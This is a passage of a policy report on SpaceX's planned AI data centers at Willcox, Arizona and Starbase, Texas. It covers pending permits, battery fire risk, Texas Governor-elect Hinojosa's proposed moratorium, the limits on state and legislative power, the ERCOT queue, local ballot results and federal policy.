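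Fire is a more serious local concern. The site is outside any fire district, and its batteries would hold 20 times as much energy as those in the building at Moss Landing, California, that burned in January 2025 and forced more than 1,000 people to evacuate. Newer installations usually put batteries in separate outdoor containers, which makes it harder for a fire to spread. The county's emergency planning committee recommended an assessment of local responders, more information about the batteries and a plan for the site's specific hazards, according to De Leon's *Emergency panel wants responder study, battery data for AI data center* (2026). SpaceX has accepted all six recommendations and agreed to pay for them. Staff would also require the company to have its own crew for electrical and battery fires before it switches on the first batteries.

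Some of the anger is about trust. One resident said supervisors had promised to cap new data centers at 200 to 400 MW, and the campus would be at least 15 times that size. Others have accused the supervisors of signing secrecy agreements, which Antenori denies. At Mayes's town hall on December 3, residents asked for binding pledges on water, power and jobs (Davis, 2026, *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox*). The proposed permit would give them much of what they want on water, some on power and nothing on jobs.

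### Approvals still needed after December 9

The county permit would not let SpaceX start construction immediately. The company would also need approvals for preparing the land, for the buildings and for electricity.

| Approval | Who decides | What SpaceX cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Land-clearing permit, drainage report and any floodplain permit | Cochise County | Clear or grade the land |
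| Construction entrance on US 191 | Arizona Department of Transportation | Clear or grade the land |
| Dust and stormwater approvals | Arizona Department of Environmental Quality | Clear or grade the land |
| Development agreement | Board of Supervisors | Get its first building permit |
| Building permits | Cochise County | Put up any building |
| Air permit for standby generators | Arizona Department of Environmental Quality | Install about 90 MW of gas generators |
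| Approval of new high-voltage lines | State line-siting committee and Arizona Corporation Commission | Use any major new line the campus needs |
| Electricity contract with the cooperatives | Arizona Corporation Commission | Receive retail electricity service |

Fort Huachuca, an Army post that tests electronics in the area, has also asked SpaceX to go through a Defense Department review of its batteries, including where they come from. County staff would deal with that request when they issue building permits.

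The air permit will probably matter much less than at Starbase, because the Willcox generators are only for outages and testing. The Corporation Commission, whose five elected members decide whether to approve the electricity contract, is the body most likely to stop the whole campus.

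## What state and federal government could still change

A yes vote in Starbase on December 9 would give SpaceX its city tax break, but the state could still delay most of the planned power plant. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott on November 3, has promised to freeze data center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She takes office on January 19, 2027.

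### Hinojosa's pledge

Hinojosa said before the election that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits", as Mesa (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. On that wording, SpaceX would keep its turbine permit, but the moratorium would cover its fuel cell application unless TCEQ approves it first. The fuel cells would supply 4.3 GW of the plant's roughly 5 GW.

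TCEQ issued the turbine permit 69 days after SpaceX applied. At the same pace, it would decide on the fuel cells on January 21, two days after Hinojosa takes office. It could easily decide sooner, because Abbott's pause covered most of those 69 days. But if the fuel cells need a full federal review, TCEQ will almost certainly not finish before Hinojosa takes office.

A freeze of a few months would do SpaceX little harm. Laws passed this spring would generally take effect on September 1, and Bloom probably can't deliver all the fuel cells before 2028 anyway. A deadlock in the Texas legislature would be much worse for the company. It holds a regular session only every other year, so if it passed nothing in 2027, a governor who kept her word might leave the freeze in place until 2029.

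Hinojosa wants laws that would require licensed union labor, ban nondisclosure agreements and end subsidies, Mesa reports. Developers would also have to show that households won't pay more for power or water. SpaceX could show this for power more easily than most developers, since Starbase is off-grid.

She also wants communities to have a say in where data centers go. At Starbase that could change very little, because SpaceX employees run the city that contains the site. If the law also gave neighboring cities a say, Brownsville would regain some of the influence it gave up in August.

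Hinojosa has sounded friendlier to business since the election. She told Fox News she looked forward to working with Musk, who had supported Abbott, as long as it benefited Texans. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think the permits issued in Abbott's last weeks will make Democrats push her to be firm, making an early deal with developers less likely.

### What a governor can do alone

A Texas governor has much less control over state agencies than a president has over most federal ones. Three commissioners with staggered six-year terms run TCEQ. Hinojosa can choose its chair and replace Abbott's directives on her first day. But she can't fire his appointees, because the Texas constitution lets governors remove only officers they appointed, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

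*Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, by Martin and Baddour (2026), reports that the new leaders can appoint environmental regulators. One TCEQ term ends in August 2027 and the next in 2029, so Hinojosa may have to wait more than two years for a majority there unless a commissioner resigns. The Senate, which Republicans still control, must also confirm her choices by a two-thirds vote.

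Gina Hinojosa's campaign called on Abbott to impose a moratorium by executive order, and she could issue one herself if elected governor. Such an order probably would not bind TCEQ, because state law gives permit decisions to the agency and requires it to grant an air permit within a reasonable time if the plant meets the standards. A company left waiting could sue. But TCEQ obeyed Abbott's order for almost two months, so it would be awkward for the agency to argue that governors have no such power. Her freeze would therefore depend heavily on whether Abbott's appointees at the agency cooperate with a Democrat.

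Hinojosa can also veto bills, and overriding her would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. She can strike individual items from the state budget, including items in TCEQ's funding. These powers help her bargain, but she can't use them to create a moratorium.

### What needs the legislature

The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31. It normally can't pass bills in the first 60 days, but the governor can lift that restriction for a subject by declaring it an emergency. A law can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it.

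Democrats won the Texas House in November, so any data center law will need support from both parties, and some already exists. Abbott, a Republican, recommended regulating the industry in June, according to *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down* (Martinez, 2026). A bill to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centers is backed by 23 of the 31 state senators, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Finance Committee.

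Repeal of the state sales tax exemption could cost SpaceX more than losing both property tax abatements. At 6.25%, the state sales tax on $15 billion of equipment would be about $940 million. Full abatements from the city and county would probably save the company roughly $600 million over ten years.

Starbase may not qualify for the exemption. The 20-year version that Abbott signed in 2015 requires a contract for at least 20 MW of transmission capacity, which an off-grid site would not have. An older version, which lasts 10 to 15 years, has no such requirement.

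A statewide moratorium seems less likely to pass than the repeal. Lawmakers could instead give counties power over data centers, which counties mostly lack now. Hill County, south of Fort Worth, appears to have been the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, but it replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers after a lawsuit (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

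### Permits and agreements SpaceX already has

| Part of the project | Position on December 5, 2026 | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine permit | Issued on November 16 | Revoke it for cause, such as a violation or false information |
| Fuel-cell permit | Pending | Delay it, demand a fuller review or refuse it |
| Federal operating permit, which TCEQ issues | Application due within 12 months of startup | Little, since a plant that applies on time can run while it waits |
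| City tax abatement | Hearing on December 9 | Very little once the city and SpaceX have signed |
| County tax abatement | Blocked on November 17 | Change the law before SpaceX asks again |

Hinojosa cannot cancel the turbine permit just because she opposes the project. TCEQ would need legal grounds to revoke it and would have to give SpaceX a chance to contest them. If SpaceX installed turbines before it had permission, that was a violation, but fines are a far more common penalty than revocation. TCEQ could also tighten the standard permit that SpaceX used, though plants already operating under it would generally have about two years to comply.

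A signed tax agreement is harder to undo because the Texas constitution forbids laws that impair contracts. The legislature could repeal chapter 312, the abatement law, or let it expire in 2029, but existing agreements would continue. Starbase could cancel its agreement if SpaceX broke the terms, but the decision would fall to a commission that includes two SpaceX employees. Opponents would probably do better to challenge the vote in court if either employee failed to properly disclose the conflict of interest.

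Local moratoriums have similar limits. Fort Worth acknowledges that the moratorium it is considering would not cover some projects with earlier approvals or vested rights, according to Texas Policy Research's *Fort Worth Moves Toward Data Center Moratorium*.

### Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6, the state's 2025 law on large electricity users, covers new customers that want at least 75 MW from the ERCOT grid. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop the project. They must also report their backup generators. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can have them switch to those generators, and utilities can cut off customers that connected after 2025.

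These duties all depend on a connection to the grid, so the law almost certainly doesn't apply to Starbase, even though the turbines alone have ten times the threshold capacity. Abbott's August audit has the same gap. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he said projects that fail the audit should be denied a grid connection, but SpaceX isn't asking for one.

The legislature could close the gap by basing the rules on a data center's size. Rules about connection studies would be pointless at Starbase, but lawmakers could usefully require off-grid sites to disclose their water use, fuel supply and generators. SpaceX would have to comply with Senate Bill 6 if it later applied to join the grid.

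### How much of ERCOT's queue will be built?

ERCOT was tracking more than 400 GW of data center projects in August, according to *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* by Kearney and Crooks (2026). By comparison, demand on the whole grid peaked at about 85.5 GW in August 2023.

Most of these projects will never be built. Developers often apply for several sites and build on one. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 400 GW of complete data centers would cost $16 trillion, about half of what the US economy produces in a year. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT counted only about half of the requested power, based on how much earlier data centers had actually used.

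Perhaps 5% to 15% of the queue will be running by the early 2030s, but that is a rough guess. Even 5% would be 20 GW, or nearly a quarter of the 2023 peak. The audit ERCOT plans to publish on December 10 may allow a better estimate.

SpaceX doesn't need a place in the queue, but the queue could still affect Starbase. The longer other developers have to wait, the more of them will build their own gas plants and compete with SpaceX for turbines and fuel.

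### The November ballot results

Voters took the side opposed to data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, from the election reference site Ballotpedia. This figure supersedes the 37 of 38 that Occhino cites, which comes from the day after the election and includes only contests with complete counts.

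| What was on the ballot | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Rezonings and other measures to allow or advance particular projects | 6 | All failed |
| Nonbinding questions for or against data centers | 9 | Opponents won all |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed, the only result favorable to developers |

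The 41 contests took place in ten states, with 21 in Ohio and none in Texas or Arizona. They are also a poor sample of American towns, because a data center usually gets onto the ballot where people are already fighting over one. The results therefore don't show that 98% of communities would vote the same way.

In a national exit poll cited by Kearney and Crooks, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their own community. In an October University of Houston poll, 79% of likely Texas voters favored limiting the number of data centers. SpaceX should therefore expect opposition in most places where it wants to build. Starbase is an exception because most of its voters work for the company.

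### Federal policy

In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and for the gas turbines and other equipment that power them. The order helps SpaceX only modestly at Starbase because the land is private and a state agency, TCEQ, issues the air permits.

Federal rules on wetlands could matter more, because a wetlands permit is the most likely route to a federal environmental review of the site. In November 2025 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed to protect fewer wetlands. To be protected, a wetland would generally have to touch a protected stream or other water body and hold surface water throughout the wet season. Parts of the Starbase tract that are wet only after storms would probably not qualify.

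The EPA also proposed in 2025 to repeal carbon dioxide limits for power plants. The repeal would make little difference at Starbase, because the limits apply to plants that can sell power to the grid.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting data center development nationwide, Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May. They would have to reintroduce any bill after the new Congress convenes on January 3. Democrats won control of Congress, but Trump would almost certainly veto a national pause. He has said he will work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

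Investigations are more likely than a pause. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Frank Pallone, who questioned SpaceX in July about its Memphis turbines, is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As chairman, he could demand the records he asked for then, including any plans to move the turbines to another site.

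### Would a freeze drive investment away?

If a freeze kept developers from building data centers in Texas, they could take their money elsewhere and might not come back when it ended. The loss could be large, since CNN estimates that a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in the state, according to Bickerton (2026) in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, attributes the state's appeal to its lack of a state income tax, plentiful land and friendly regulation, and cites figures showing almost no vacant data center space there.

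Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, argued for a temporary moratorium anyway in *For the future of Texas, pause data centers* (Miller, 2026), warning that the largest data centers were rapidly using up land, water and power. Developers also have fewer alternatives to Texas than they did a year ago. New York has a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers, and Georgia has elected a governor who campaigned for a pause.

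The jobs argument is weaker than the investment argument because data centers employ few people once they open. Construction workers would lose more from a long freeze, though many could work on projects that already have permits. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says its members will keep building.

SpaceX can move its computers more easily than most companies because it has sites near Memphis and plans another at Willcox. The day after the election, Musk wrote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", but they are years away, and SpaceX wants to train the model for them at Starbase. SpaceX also has a turbine permit and has committed up to $220 million to Brownsville, so a freeze on new permits is unlikely to make it abandon the first phases. The fuel cells are easier to move because SpaceX has not announced an order, and it could well put them in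 another state if a freeze lasted long.
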